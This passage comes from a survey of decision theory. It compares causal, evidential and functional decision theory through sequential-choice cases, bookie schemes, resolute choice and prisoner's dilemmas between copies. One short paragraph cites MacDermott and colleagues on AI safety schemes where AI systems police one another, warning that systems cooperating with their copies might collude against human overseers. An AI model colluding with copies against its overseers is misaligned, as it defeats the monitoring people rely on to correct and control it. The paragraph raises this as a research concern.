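Apart from the lost money, the circle of preferences seems to break a basic rule about choice, the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Under this rule, if it would be wrong to choose X when the only alternative is Y, adding a third option Z cannot make X acceptable. In a joke attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, a diner offered steak or chicken orders the steak, then switches to chicken when the waiter mentions that there is also fish. The switch seems absurd because fish has nothing to do with whether chicken is better than steak.

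In Utility Cycle, CDT forbids taking box A when the only alternative is B, B when the only alternative is C, and C when the only alternative is A. When all three boxes are available, CDT either forbids every choice or permits taking a box that it forbids in one of the two-box choices.

Gallow answers that the principle applies only if the smaller choice is really part of the larger one. For example, a dinner guest whose boss offers soda or beer might choose soda to avoid looking like a drunkard. If the boss also offers whiskey, the guest might choose beer to avoid looking either prim or intemperate. The guest isn't irrational to switch, because the offer of whiskey changes what choosing beer suggests to the boss.

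Adding box C does not change the value of A or B under any forecast, or the probability of any forecast given that the player takes A or B. Gallow needs another reason to treat C as relevant, and finds it in the circle of preferences. With only A and B available, everything favours B. Once C is added, C is preferable to B and A is preferable to C, which gives the player some reason to prefer A to B. So Gallow adds a condition called No New Cycles, under which a smaller choice counts as part of a larger one only if none of its options belongs to a circle of pairwise preferences with any of the added options. Because C creates such a circle, the principle does not apply to this case, and Gallow's version of CDT rates the three boxes equally.

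Causalists might prefer to say that adding C matters because it changes how likely the player is to take A or B. Gallow rejects this because almost any extra option would have that effect, so the principle would hardly ever apply. Causalists might say instead that adding C changes the probabilities of the forecasts. But those probabilities also change as the player deliberates, so thinking about a decision would turn it into a different one.

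No New Cycles helps Gallow's version of CDT more than the orthodox one. Suppose a player must choose between boxes F and G, and the predictor is 80 per cent reliable. If the forecast was F, box F contains $50 and G is empty. If it was G, box G contains $60 and F is empty. For a player who is equally likely to take either box, F has a U of 25 and G has a U of 30, so orthodox CDT recommends G. Now add F*, a duplicate of F that contains $50 whenever F does, and suppose the predictor does not distinguish between the two. A player who is equally likely to take any of the three boxes thinks it 60 per cent likely that the forecast was F or F*, so the U of F rises to 30 and the U of G falls to 24. Adding the duplicate makes F acceptable without creating a cycle of preferences, so orthodox CDT violates the principle even with Gallow's condition in place.

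Someone who thinks the circle is itself a sign of irrationality will not be persuaded by a condition that makes an exception for circles. Gallow acknowledges that the condition also does not recover the $60. He accepts the loss as a tragedy of the commons among the player's successive selves, who cannot bind one another. But causalists who accept this have to give up Wells's argument that evidentialists are irrational because they pay not to see a light and end up poorer. Evidentialists can reply that they too lost money through a series of individually rational choices and could not bind themselves either.

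## Plans and single acts: what a losing sequence proves

Gallow's defence of paying the $60 relies on the general claim that a series of choices can turn out badly even though each choice in it was rational. Spencer, who rejects CDT because of Two Rooms, also accepts this claim. He came to accept it because of a case he adapted from Ahmed and calls Ahmed's Insurance, in which a causalist may take a sure loss.

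A player may take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that holds $10. A reliable predictor has put $50 in the opaque box if it predicted the player would take that box alone, or a $50 debt if it predicted the player would take both. Before the opaque box is open, the player must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75. A bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The player knows all of this from the start.

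| Boxes taken and bet | Opaque box holds $50 | Opaque box holds a debt |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque alone, bet for | +$75 | −$125 |
| Opaque alone, bet against | +$25 | +$25 |
| Both, bet for | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both, bet against | +$135 | −$65 |

One sequence guarantees a gain of $25 and another a loss of $15. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, betting for the predictor is worth 0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 75 = $15 and betting against is worth −$15. Causalists and evidentialists therefore both bet for the predictor at the second stage, whichever boxes they took, and both can foresee this at the first stage.

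Let d be the player's probability, before choosing, that the opaque box holds a debt. Given the bet that will follow, taking the opaque box alone has a U of 75(1 − d) − 125d = 75 − 200d, and taking both has a U of −15. Taking both has the higher U if d is above 0.45. If d is 0.5, for example, taking the opaque box alone has a U of −25, so a player who maximizes U takes both boxes, bets for the predictor and is certain to lose $15. An evidentialist takes the opaque box alone, which has a V of 0.9 × 75 − 0.1 × 125 = $55.

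### Which causalists take the loss

Leaning towards an act makes it look better here, whereas in Adversarial Offer leaning towards a box makes it look worse. A player who is likely to take both boxes should expect a debt, and expecting a debt is a reason to take both. A player who starts out more than about 44 per cent likely to take both boxes, and keeps revising their probabilities, ends up sure of taking both, while one who starts below that figure ends up taking only the opaque box. Both acts are ratifiable, so ratifiability doesn't rule out the loss.

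Gallow's version of CDT recommends the losing choice whatever the player believed at the start. If we suppose the player has taken only the opaque box, that choice beats taking both by $70 ($55 against −$15). If we suppose they have taken both, taking both beats taking only the opaque box by a larger margin, $90 (−$15 against −$105).

Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, shows how a causalist might escape a sure loss in Psycho Insurance, a similar case from Ahmed's book. Pressing a button costs $1 if a predictor forecast that the player would press it and pays $1 if not. Not pressing costs nothing. The player can then accept a bet that pays 50 cents if the forecast was right and costs $1.50 if it was wrong. A player who presses and bets loses 50 cents whatever the forecast. Pressing is stable, since a player sure of pressing expects to lose $1.50 by not pressing and then betting, rather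 than 50 cents. But not pressing is also stable, and a player sure of not pressing expects to gain 50 cents from the bet.

Schwarz's preferred theory, best-equilibrium CDT, recommends the stable act with the best prospects, given that the player has chosen it. The player therefore doesn't press the button. In Ahmed's Insurance, the same rule recommends taking only the opaque box. Some causalists may find the rule uncomfortably close to managing the news, because it ranks the stable acts by their V. Schwarz says that one equilibrium is better than another because it brings better news about one's options. The rule still differs from EDT, because it never recommends an act that, once the player had settled on it, would look worse than another.

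Schwarz suspects that even a more permissive causalist, who accepts any stable act, can avoid the loss. Suppose a player in Ahmed's Insurance is sure of taking both boxes, and so believes that the opaque box holds a debt. Had they taken only the opaque box, they might still have believed it held a debt and concluded that the predictor was wrong. In that case they would have bet against the predictor and gained $25, so taking both boxes would not be stable. This argument depends on what the player would have believed had they acted differently, which Schwarz does not think is obvious.

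### The same act, before and after

Ahmed (2018) argues in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective* that guaranteed losses of this kind show that CDT is wrong. Causalists ignore what an act indicates while they are deciding whether to do it, but treat the act as evidence in their next decision. Ahmed blames the idea that agents have a special perspective on the acts they are contemplating, which makes connections that any observer can see irrelevant or invisible to them.

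For example, when choosing, the player who takes both boxes puts the chance of a debt at 50 per cent for either option. A minute later, having learned only what they chose, they put it at 90 per cent and stake $75 on being right. An observer would have said all along that people who take both boxes have a 90 per cent chance of a debt.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, build this asymmetry into a formal theory. Their causal agent predicts the next observation by adding up, over all hidden states s,

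P(s given the history) × P(observation given s, the history and the present act).

The history includes the agent's earlier acts, so they count as evidence about s. The present act appears only in the second factor, where it is treated as an outside intervention. Everitt and colleagues prove that this prediction stays the same if the agent intervenes on a whole future plan instead of the present act alone, because an act treated as an intervention is never evidence. They therefore find only one sequential version of CDT but two of EDT, depending on whether the agent treats the next act or the whole plan as evidence.

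The theorem concerns only the next observation, so it does not show that CDT ranks plans and single acts alike. When the agent evaluates payoffs two steps away, the present act has become part of the history and counts as evidence. Their formula implies that this causal agent would take one box if Newcomb's boxes paid out one step after the choice and nothing informative happened in between. Few causalists would accept that a delay in payment could matter so much. Spencer's calculation avoids this result by keeping d fixed for the whole sequence, even though the player will have revised it by the time they bet. A causalist, unlike an evidentialist, therefore has to decide which probabilities to use for later payoffs.

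### Two selves with one bank account

Spencer defends both of the causalist's choices by treating the player at each stage as a separate person. The table lists the U of each sequence, first for the earlier self and then for the later self, for a player who starts out thinking a debt is as likely as not.

| | Later self bets for | Later self bets against |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self takes the opaque box alone | −25, 55 | 25, 25 |
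| Earlier self takes both | −15, −15 | 35, −45 |

Taking both boxes is $10 better for the earlier self whichever bet follows. Betting for the predictor is $30 better for the later self whichever boxes they have. The two selves end up with −15 each, although both would have preferred the sequence worth 25. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and most causalists think it is rational for both players to defect in one. The game has exactly this form only if d is between 0.45 and 0.55. Above 0.55, the earlier self would take the opaque box alone if they could count on the later self to bet against the predictor, but they can't.

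Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that rational choices can together lead to disaster, using a case with no predictor. Meacham (2010) explains the case in *Binding and Its Consequences*. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time over two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, an outcome worth −10 to her. Her decisions about different pieces are independent of one another.

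Taking any one piece cannot change whether Eve takes finitely or infinitely many, so she is better off taking it whatever she does about the others. She therefore takes them all and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had refused every piece. Since her choices are not evidence about each other, EDT recommends the same choices as CDT. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame the outcome on Eve's inability to commit irrevocably to a plan.

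Schwarz objects to Gallow's use of this kind of defence for the $60 fee. He argues that a tragedy of the commons can never arise among agents who care only about the group's total good, and that a player's successive selves all want the same total payoff. This is right for a finite problem if the selves also agree on the probabilities. No single self could then do better by departing from the plan they all rank highest. They might fail to coordinate on that plan, but they could not be in a prisoner's dilemma. The argument doesn't apply to Eve because she has no best plan. Any plan to accept a finite number of pieces would be improved by accepting one more.

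The selves in Ahmed's Insurance have the same goal but assign different probabilities. The earlier self puts the chance of a debt at 50 per cent, while the later self puts it at 10 or 90 per cent, depending on which boxes they took. Such a disagreement is enough to create a dilemma. In Utility Cycle, too, the later self knows which box the earlier self named and has different opinions about the contents. Schwarz's objection therefore seems hasty in both cases.

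But this disagreement hardly gives CDT independent support. An evidentialist's earlier self already treats each act as evidence, and so values the four sequences as the later self does. Both rank taking the opaque box and betting for the predictor highest, at $55, so they face no dilemma. The causalist's selves disagree because the earlier one does not treat the present act as evidence, which is what Ahmed objects to. The analogy makes the two causalist choices understandable, but it cannot persuade someone who thinks the earlier self uses the wrong probabilities.

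### Choosing a plan and carrying it out

In his book, Ahmed uses a related case, Newcomb Insurance, to attack the dominance argument for two-boxing. Schwarz describes the case and replies in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. The transparent box is now empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the forecast was one-boxing and nothing otherwise. The player then makes the same bet as before, and is almost certain that the forecast was right.

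| Boxes taken and bet | Forecast was one box | Forecast was both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet for | +$125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet against | +$75 | +$75 |
| Both, bet for | +$25 | +$25 |
| Both, bet against | +$175 | −$25 |

Whether a player takes one box or both, betting that the predictor was right leaves them $50 worse off than making the other box choice and betting that the predictor was wrong. This is true whatever the predictor forecast, so both sequences are dominated. Yet a player who follows CDT will bet that the predictor was right once they have chosen their boxes, so CDT always leads to one of these sequences.

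Causalists say that one should not choose an act if one knows that some identifiable alternative would have been better. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this rule for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts. He thinks that causalists who reject the rule for sequences have no reason left to accept it for single acts, and so have no dominance argument for taking both of Newcomb's boxes. In Ahmed's Insurance, the evidentialist's sequence is also dominated, by the sequence of taking both boxes and betting against the predictor, but evidentialists never relied on dominance.

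Schwarz replies that the rule for acts is about making the most of one's present situation. A whole plan is not an option for someone who controls only the first step. Someone choosing boxes can't yet place the bet, just as neither player in a prisoner's dilemma can make both of them cooperate.

He admits that this leaves a puzzle. A plan is *choosable* if it would be a rational choice for someone whose options were whole plans, and *implementable* if the agent could rationally do what it specifies at each choice point. One would expect a plan to be choosable if and only if it is implementable, at least for a rational agent whose desires stay the same and who learns nothing relevant along the way. Gallow illustrates a weaker version of this idea with a menu. If a diner can rationally order steak from a menu that also offers chicken and fish, a diner who must first decide whether to have the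 fish can rationally decline it and go on to choose between steak and chicken.

Orthodox CDT violates the principle in both directions. The plan with the highest U always includes a bet against the predictor, which the player will not make when the time comes, and the sequence the player does carry out has a lower U than some other plan. If the player orders the boxes and places the bet on a single form, CDT recommends betting against the predictor. If the player uses two forms and hands in the second a minute after the first, CDT recommends betting for the predictor, although nothing has happened in that minute except the first choice.

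Schwarz accepts this difference because a player with one form controls both acts at once and a player with two forms does not. A player who has taken one box might regret not taking both, since a bet against the predictor would then have won. But if they had taken both, they would still have bet for the predictor and won less, so Schwarz thinks they have nothing to regret. The better sequence differs from the actual one in both acts, and the player never controls both at once.

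### When planning makes things worse

Best-equilibrium CDT also recommends different choices for whole plans and single steps, and a player who chooses a whole plan can do worse. Suppose the player can toss a coin to decide how many boxes to take, and the predictor can foresee the toss but not how it lands. A player choosing a whole plan would toss the coin and bet against the predictor, for an average of $75. A player choosing one step at a time would take one box and bet for the predictor, for an expected $125.

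As Schwarz explains, the planner has worse boxes. The predictor foresees that the step-by-step player will take one box, so it puts $100 in it. The planner will toss a coin, so the planner's box is as likely to be empty as full. If the box is full, both players average $125. If it were empty, the planner would average $25 and the step-by-step player would lose $75. Being able to choose a plan helps a player make the most of a given box, but it is also evidence that the box is worse. Causalists explain their lower winnings in Newcomb's problem in the same way, and the explanation is just as good here.

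His account is harder to defend if there is no coin and the predictor can foresee how any indecision will end. The player's only stable attitude to the four plans is then to be undecided between taking one box and taking both, while being sure of betting for the predictor. The player's plans now agree with what the player will do about the bet. But both of the plans the player is undecided between are dominated, and dominance was supposed to make two-boxing compelling.

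A weaker and more popular principle is that if a plan is choosable at the start, the rest of it should still be choosable after the agent has carried out the first part. Schwarz proves that permissive CDT, which allows any stable act, satisfies this principle, but his Two Buttons case shows that best-equilibrium CDT violates it. In that case, a predictor forecasts whether the player will press each of two buttons. If the predictor forecast that the player would press only the first, the player gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 otherwise. If the predictor made any other forecast, the player gets $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise.

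Pressing both is the only stable plan, and the player expects $10 from it. Planning to press only the first is unstable, because a player with that plan would expect $12 but see that pressing neither would have paid $15. Once the player has pressed the first button, pressing neither is no longer possible, so leaving the second alone becomes stable. It also indicates a forecast that pays $12, so the player abandons the plan to press both. A causalist can avoid this by adopting the permissive version, but that version may allow the sure loss in Psycho Insurance, which best-equilibrium CDT rules out.

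### Sticking to the best plan

The mismatch would disappear if agents carried out the plan they judged best at the start. Edward McClennen called this *resolute choice* in 1990. A resolute agent does what the plan requires even when, without the plan, they would now prefer something else. This requires rejecting a principle McClennen called separability. As Oesterheld and Conitzer use the term, separability means that what one should do in a situation does not depend on which decisions one has already faced or could have faced. Policy-CDT also rejects separability, which is why a choice about a peppermint could determine how many of Newcomb's boxes to take.

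Resolute choice does not help much in Ahmed's Insurance. If a causalist thinks the chance of a debt is 50 per cent, their best plan is to take both boxes and bet against the predictor, which has a U of $35. A resolute causalist carries out this plan and, if the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, averages 0.1 × 135 − 0.9 × 65 = −$45, three times the loss they were trying to avoid. They would choose the plan that guarantees $25 only if they thought the chance of a debt was above 55 per cent.

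Causalists can consistently reply that −$45 is the plan's V and that they never agreed to judge plans by V. This reply makes resolute choice useful to someone who worries only about guaranteed losses. Policy-CDT likewise replaced a guaranteed loss with a larger average loss in the Opt-Out case.

Resolve is different from changing one's later incentives. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent facing Newcomb's problem can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that imposes a $2,000 penalty for taking both boxes. A causalist signs before the predictor makes the forecast, because signing makes the predictor more likely to put the million in the box, but does not sign after the forecast. Once the contract is signed, taking one box is $1,000 better than taking both, so the causalist needs no resolve to do it.

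Meacham distinguishes two corresponding senses of "binding" oneself. In one, the agent has additional acts that lead straight to a plan's outcome, and in the other, the willpower to carry out whatever they have planned. He points out that willpower cannot improve the results of someone who follows standard decision theory at every step. They would have carried out a plan that agrees with the theory's advice at each step anyway, and carrying out any other plan means that they no longer follow the theory.

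Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne have the first sense in mind. Meacham attributes to them what he calls the Binding Principle, that a bad result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Under this principle, Eve's expulsion does not count against standard decision theory, because she could have bound herself to accept a large but finite number of pieces.

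The principle would be an awkward defence for causalists because it excuses EDT in two cases they have used to answer the charge that causalists end up poor. An evidentialist who could bind themselves in advance would take only one box in Newcomb's problem even when both are transparent, and would back the Yankees in the baseball bets. The principle also does not excuse CDT in Newcomb's problem itself if the predictor made the forecast before the player was born, because binding would then come too late to influence it.

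It also does not fully excuse the result in Ahmed's Insurance. A causalist who could bind themselves after the forecast, and who thought a debt as likely as not, would choose the plan that loses $45 on average. They would pay up to $50 for the power to bind themselves, since that plan has a U of 35 and the sequence they would otherwise follow has a U of −15. Meacham rejects the Binding Principle. He compares it to an earlier attempt to excuse decision theories by appealing to mixed acts, in which an agent leaves the choice to chance, and thinks both fail for similar reasons.

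### Inconsistency beyond causal decision theory

Gerard Rothfus, who proposed the plan-based version of CDT, later argued in *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) that inconsistency over time is not a special fault of CDT or EDT. The charge depends on certain assumptions about what agents know and believe, and under those assumptions every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates faces a similar charge. A critic who rejects CDT for being inconsistent must therefore give up one of the postulates, challenge the assumptions, or accept some inconsistency in whatever theory replaces CDT.

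This weakens the argument from inconsistency more than the argument from lost money. Two theories may both be inconsistent over time, yet one may do worse than the other in the same problem. In Ahmed's Insurance, evidentialists gain $55 on average while some causalists are certain to lose $15, and a general result about inconsistency does not remove that difference.

*Deference and Decision*, a forthcoming paper that Rothfus lists on PhilPeople, shows separately that no theory can satisfy both of two principles if it agrees with CDT and EDT whenever those two agree. The first principle is that an agent should never assess an act by the value of events that its evidence rules out. The second is that if an agent knows what a better-informed version of itself would do, it should already do the same.

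Newcomb's problem shows how EDT violates the second principle. Evidentialists know that they would take both boxes if they could see inside the opaque one, but they take only one while it is closed. A theory that recommends leaving the $1,000 even when both boxes are transparent avoids this conflict, but it contradicts both CDT and EDT. It also seems to violate the first principle, because it gives weight to the possibility that the box is empty when the player can see that it is full.

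EDT has other difficulties with plans. In *Dynamic consistency in the logic of decision* (2020), Rothfus shows that EDT is consistent over time within a restricted class of problems, but not in general. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which two sequential versions of EDT disagree. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and causes unpleasant symptoms. An agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. Petting the kitten is pleasant and does not cause infection, but infected people are more likely to do it.

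Both evidential agents would refuse to pet the kitten. The one who treats only the next act as evidence still goes to the doctor for the test. The one who treats the whole plan as evidence reasons that someone who would refuse to pet a kitten is probably healthy, and so does not pay for the test. This agent skips a useful test because of how they would behave towards a kitten they may never meet. The causal agent goes to the doctor and pets the kitten.

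## Copies and similar agents: correlation without a predictor

Most of the losses described so far depend on an accurate predictor, so causalists can often reply that nobody could predict them that well. They can't say this about the prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, where each player's choice is evidence about the other's simply because the two think alike.

### One round against an exact copy

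Suppose a computer program plays against an exact copy of itself. Each must cooperate or defect without communicating, and each cares only about its own score. The program's payoffs are:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Let p be the program's probability that the copy will cooperate. Then U is 3p for cooperating and 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p for defecting. Defecting has the higher U by 1 + p, which is at least 1 for any p, so CDT recommends it. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1.

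If the program is deterministic and both copies have the same information, they are certain to make the same choice. V is therefore 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and an evidentialist cooperates. Over 1,000 rounds, each played as if it were the only one, causalist copies collect 1,000 points each and evidentialist copies collect 3,000. (Causalists may also have a reason to cooperate if they remember earlier rounds and the game continues indefinitely, because one choice can then influence later ones.)

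The theories can differ even if the players are not exact copies. If the players make the same choice with probability r, V is 3r for cooperating and 5 − 4r for defecting, so an evidentialist cooperates when r is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. The threshold falls to 50.05 per cent, as in Newcomb's problem, if mutual cooperation pays each player $1,000,000 and defecting adds $1,000. Neal considers a player whose knowledge of how similar people choose is equivalent to having watched some of them play, half of whom cooperated. The player's own choice is one more observation. Neal calculates that, with these larger payoffs, it is enough to make an evidentialist cooperate if the player has seen fewer than 1,000 others. With the smaller payoffs in the table, an evidentialist who had seen only two others would still defect.

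The causalist copies earn less than the evidentialist ones, but neither could have earned more given that the other defected. A program whose copy defects can get at most 1, which defecting guarantees, while cooperating guarantees nothing. Causalists can therefore say that the cooperators had better opportunities, as they say of one-boxers in Newcomb's problem. That reply is a little harder to defend here, because nobody set out to reward irrational players, and each causalist has poor opportunities only because the other player is a causalist too.

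### A bookie with no foresight

Some critics of CDT have suggested in online discussions that a bookie could make money from several similar causalists without predicting any of them. Adapting Adversarial Offer gives such a scheme. The bookie puts two causalists in separate rooms and offers each a choice of two tickets, A and B, at $1 apiece. Each causalist may buy at most one. A ticket pays $3 unless the person in the other room buys the same kind.

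The other person's choice now replaces the forecast, so at least one ticket always has a U of at least 50 cents, as in Adversarial Offer. If the two causalists are exact copies with the same opinions, they both buy the same ticket and lose $1 each, although either could have kept the dollar by buying nothing.

The bookie doesn't need to know which ticket the buyers will choose. She makes money on average as long as they choose the same one more than two-thirds of the time. Cutting the prize to $2.10, which would still tempt a causalist, lowers that threshold to about 52 per cent.

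Replacing the predictor with similar buyers removes the objection that nobody could predict a causalist's choice in such detail, but the buyers must be alike in whatever settles their choice, including how they break ties. If each tosses a coin, their choices match only half the time, and each gains 50 cents on average with the $3 prize. Orthodox CDT doesn't require them to toss a coin, though. Schwarz's advice to stay undecided helps only if something different breaks the tie in each room, which won't happen with two copies of a deterministic program.

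The bookie must also prevent the buyers from coordinating. If the doors had numbers, the buyers could agree beforehand that the person in room 1 would buy A and the person in room 2 would buy B, and the bookie would lose $4. So she has to find people who think alike and keep their situations alike. This would be hard with humans but fairly easy with software.

### The same procedure in two places

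*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares such agents to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both are working and adding 6288 and 1048, both will show 7336. Someone who sees one display can be almost sure what the other shows, even if the calculators have different designs and neither affects the other, because both are computing the same sum. Two decisions have a similar link, *logical dependence*, if they are outputs of the same procedure on the same input. Yudkowsky and Soares call the dependence of both decisions on that procedure "subjunctive dependence".

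U leaves this link out because it treats the act as an outside intervention in the causal graph, which changes only the act's effects. The copy's act is not one of those effects, so it has the same probability p whether the program cooperates or defects. The calculation therefore gives weight to the payoffs of 5 and 0, which require the copies to choose differently, even though two working copies of a deterministic program with the same input never do.

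Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that agents should choose the output of their decision procedure instead of a single physical act. Under their functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should ask which output would lead to the best outcome, given that the same output occurs wherever the procedure runs. The program gets 3 if its procedure outputs "cooperate", because both copies then cooperate, and 1 if it outputs "defect". An FDT agent therefore cooperates with its copy. It also refuses the bookie's tickets, because it expects its copy to buy whichever ticket it buys.

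An FDT agent defects against a program that always defects or always cooperates, just as a CDT agent would, because the program's choice does not depend on the agent's decision procedure. MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT, says that FDT usually behaves like CDT.

FDT also differs from EDT by ignoring correlations that don't come from a shared procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with the smoking lesion, a standard example that works like the ginger tea. A lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidentialist abstains, if we set aside the tickle defense. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion doesn't contain a model of the agent's reasoning and would be there whatever the agent's decision procedure outputs. But the same agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor uses an accurate model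 of how the agent decides.

Causalists would commit to taking one box before the forecast if they could, but they would see no point in committing not to smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as evidence that the two cases differ in a way that matters for choice. Causalists can agree that the difference matters before the forecast but deny that it matters afterwards.

### Drawing the link in a graph

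MacDermott and colleagues show where the theories differ by adding a second layer to an ordinary causal graph. In their *mechanised* graphs, each variable has a mechanism, itself a variable, that determines how it responds to its causes. A decision's mechanism is the agent's policy, which in Newcomb's problem takes the place of the disposition that influences both the prediction and the act.

There are two ways to draw the dilemma with a copy. In the physical version, the shared source code has an arrow to each copy's policy, and each policy has an arrow to that copy's act. Changing one policy does not affect the other, much as damaging one of two calculators does not affect the other. In the logical version, changing the agent's policy means changing what the source code does wherever it runs, so an arrow goes from the agent's policy to the copy's.

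| Theory | What the agent supposes | Newcomb's problem | Dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | A different act | Both boxes | Defect |
| Policy-CDT | A different policy, for this agent only | One box | Defect |
| FDT | A different policy, wherever the code runs | One box | Cooperate |
| EDT | Learning that the act is performed | One box | Cooperate |

Policy-CDT, which Oesterheld and Conitzer considered as a repair for the Opt-Out case, takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the forecast depends on the player's policy. It still defects against a copy, because neither copy's policy causes the other's. So choosing a policy instead of an act is not enough to produce cooperation. An agent must also treat logical dependence as causal influence, or else treat its act as evidence of what its copy will do.

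MacDermott and colleagues point out a serious practical difficulty with the logical graph. Researchers can estimate V by watching people and U by running a randomised trial, but nobody can yet say, even in principle, how to find out what would happen if a procedure had a different output everywhere. For two known copies, a programmer could edit the shared code and run both, but that test doesn't help when the other agent is merely similar or when a predictor uses a rough model. EDT recommends cooperating with a copy based on ordinary observed frequencies.

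Cooperation between copies isn't always good for others. MacDermott and colleagues note that some proposals for AI safety use AI systems to police one another and rely on each system to act against the others. Systems that cooperate with their copies might collude against their human overseers.

### If the procedure had a different output

It is also unclear what an FDT agent should imagine when it considers an action it won't take. If a procedure outputs "defect" for a certain input, that is a mathematical fact. To evaluate cooperation, the agent must suppose that the procedure outputs "cooperate" for that input, which is as impossible as 6288 and 1048 adding up to 7337. Philosophers call a claim about what would follow from something impossible a *counterpossible*. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they have no satisfactory account of counterpossibles, and regard this as FDT's main drawback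 compared with CDT.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, explains why this is more than a missing detail. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. FDT agents who reasoned like that could conclude both that defecting would make the copy cooperate and that it would make the copy defect. They must therefore keep some mathematical facts and give up others, and their probabilities may no longer obey the usual laws. They also need to know whether the procedure, if it had a different output in this problem, would have a different output in other problems too. If so, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of doing something else on another occasion.

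In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek replies that most people never face this puzzle. Suppose someone has written 7 on a slip of paper. The number 7 could not have been even, but the number on the slip could have been, since the person could have written 8. Likewise, someone who doesn't know exactly which procedure they follow can suppose that "the procedure I follow" recommends cooperating. This supposition isn't impossible, because they might have followed a different procedure.

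The puzzle returns for agents who are certain which procedure they follow, such as programs that can read their own source code. This is a problem for FDT because these agents are also the most likely to meet exact copies of themselves. Kocurek thinks the puzzle can be solved even for them. Philosophers have proposed adding impossible worlds to the possible ones, drawing causal models that include mathematical facts, and treating counterpossibles as claims about what would be true if certain words meant something else. But an agent still needs to know how probable each consequence is, and there is no agreed way to work that out.

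Causalists deny that they imagine anything impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares accuse them of imagining that an agent's act changes while the output of its decision procedure stays the same. Schwarz replies that causalists who ask what would happen if a player took one box do imagine that the player's procedure recommends taking one box, but don't assume that anything else would be different as a result. In the dilemma with a copy, a causalist can suppose that this program cooperates while the other does whatever it was going to do, though this means imagining that the two are no longer perfect copies.

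### Is cooperating with a copy rational?

Schwarz also thinks FDT gives the wrong answer in the dilemma, and that a selfish player should defect. He grants that in a world like ours, purely selfish people might do better over a lifetime if they followed FDT. But, as in his reply to Ahmed, he prefers to compare people who face the same situation, and he admits he can't prove this is the right test.

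Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this kind of objection by separating fair problems from unfair ones. A problem that rewards people for using a particular theory is unfair to everyone else. They think it is fair to reward people for a predicted act, because anyone can get the reward by predictably performing it. Schwarz answers that causalists will not call Newcomb's problem fair in this sense, since the payoff also depends on what is already in the box.

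He offers a case in which following FDT leaves people worse off. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He thinks his father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose existing is worth 100 to him, having children would lower his welfare by 40, and his father is 50 per cent likely to have used the same procedure. If the procedure recommended not having children, there would be a 50 per cent chance that he had never existed, so that output is worth 50 under FDT, while having children is worth 60. He therefore has children. A causalist in his position would take his own existence for granted, have no children and be 40 better off.

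As an alternative to FDT, Schwarz suggests giving causalists different desires. If a causalist in the dilemma cares about the copy's score as much as its own, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to it, mutual defection is worth 2, and the other two outcomes are worth 5. Cooperating is then better whatever the copy does. This holds as long as the causalist gives the copy's score more than two-thirds of the weight it gives its own. Schwarz thinks such causalists would do well in a world like ours, where people often face prisoner's dilemmas and almost never face Newcomb's problem.

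This is a good explanation of why decent people cooperate, but it doesn't stop the bookie from profiting. Suppose two copies pool their money, and each thinks the other is 90 per cent likely to buy ticket A and 10 per cent likely to buy B. If one of them buys B, their joint profit has a U of 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 2 = $3.40. Buying nothing has a U of $2, the profit on the other's ticket. They both buy B and lose $2 between them because, although they share a goal, each treats the other's choice as fixed while making the same choice.

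### From the smoking lesion to the prisoner's dilemma

In his 2026 paper, Neal defends CDT with a series of cases. The first is the ordinary smoking lesion problem, where almost everybody accepts CDT's advice to smoke, even if evidentialists reach the same answer through the tickle defense.

Neal then supposes that everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless. The lesion instead makes people more likely to use a decision rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking. Because everyone wants to smoke, a craving no longer indicates the lesion, but deciding to smoke does. EDT seems to recommend abstaining, while Neal thinks people should still smoke. He asks whether, if you noticed that people who reason well get cancer more often, you would expect to avoid it by reasoning badly. An evidentialist would also pay for a test for the lesion, despite knowing that they would smoke whatever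 the result.

The next case is an *impersonal* Newcomb problem, in which the predictor fills everybody's opaque box or nobody's. Participants know that either 80 per cent or 20 per cent of the population would take one box, but not which. The predictor knows which, and puts the million in everybody's opaque box if one-boxers are the majority. If participants start out thinking the two possibilities equally likely and regard themselves as typical, taking one box makes them 80 per cent confident that the million is there. V is then $800,000 for taking one box and $201,000 for taking both.

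Everyone in the population gets an opaque box with the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the "why aren't you rich?" objection doesn't apply to them. Neal argues that the same reasoning should hold when the predictor sorts people into categories, such as those who eat spaghetti or bowl well, and makes a separate forecast for each category. Countless causes may link a person's choice to the choices of others in the category, but two-boxing is better whatever those causes are.

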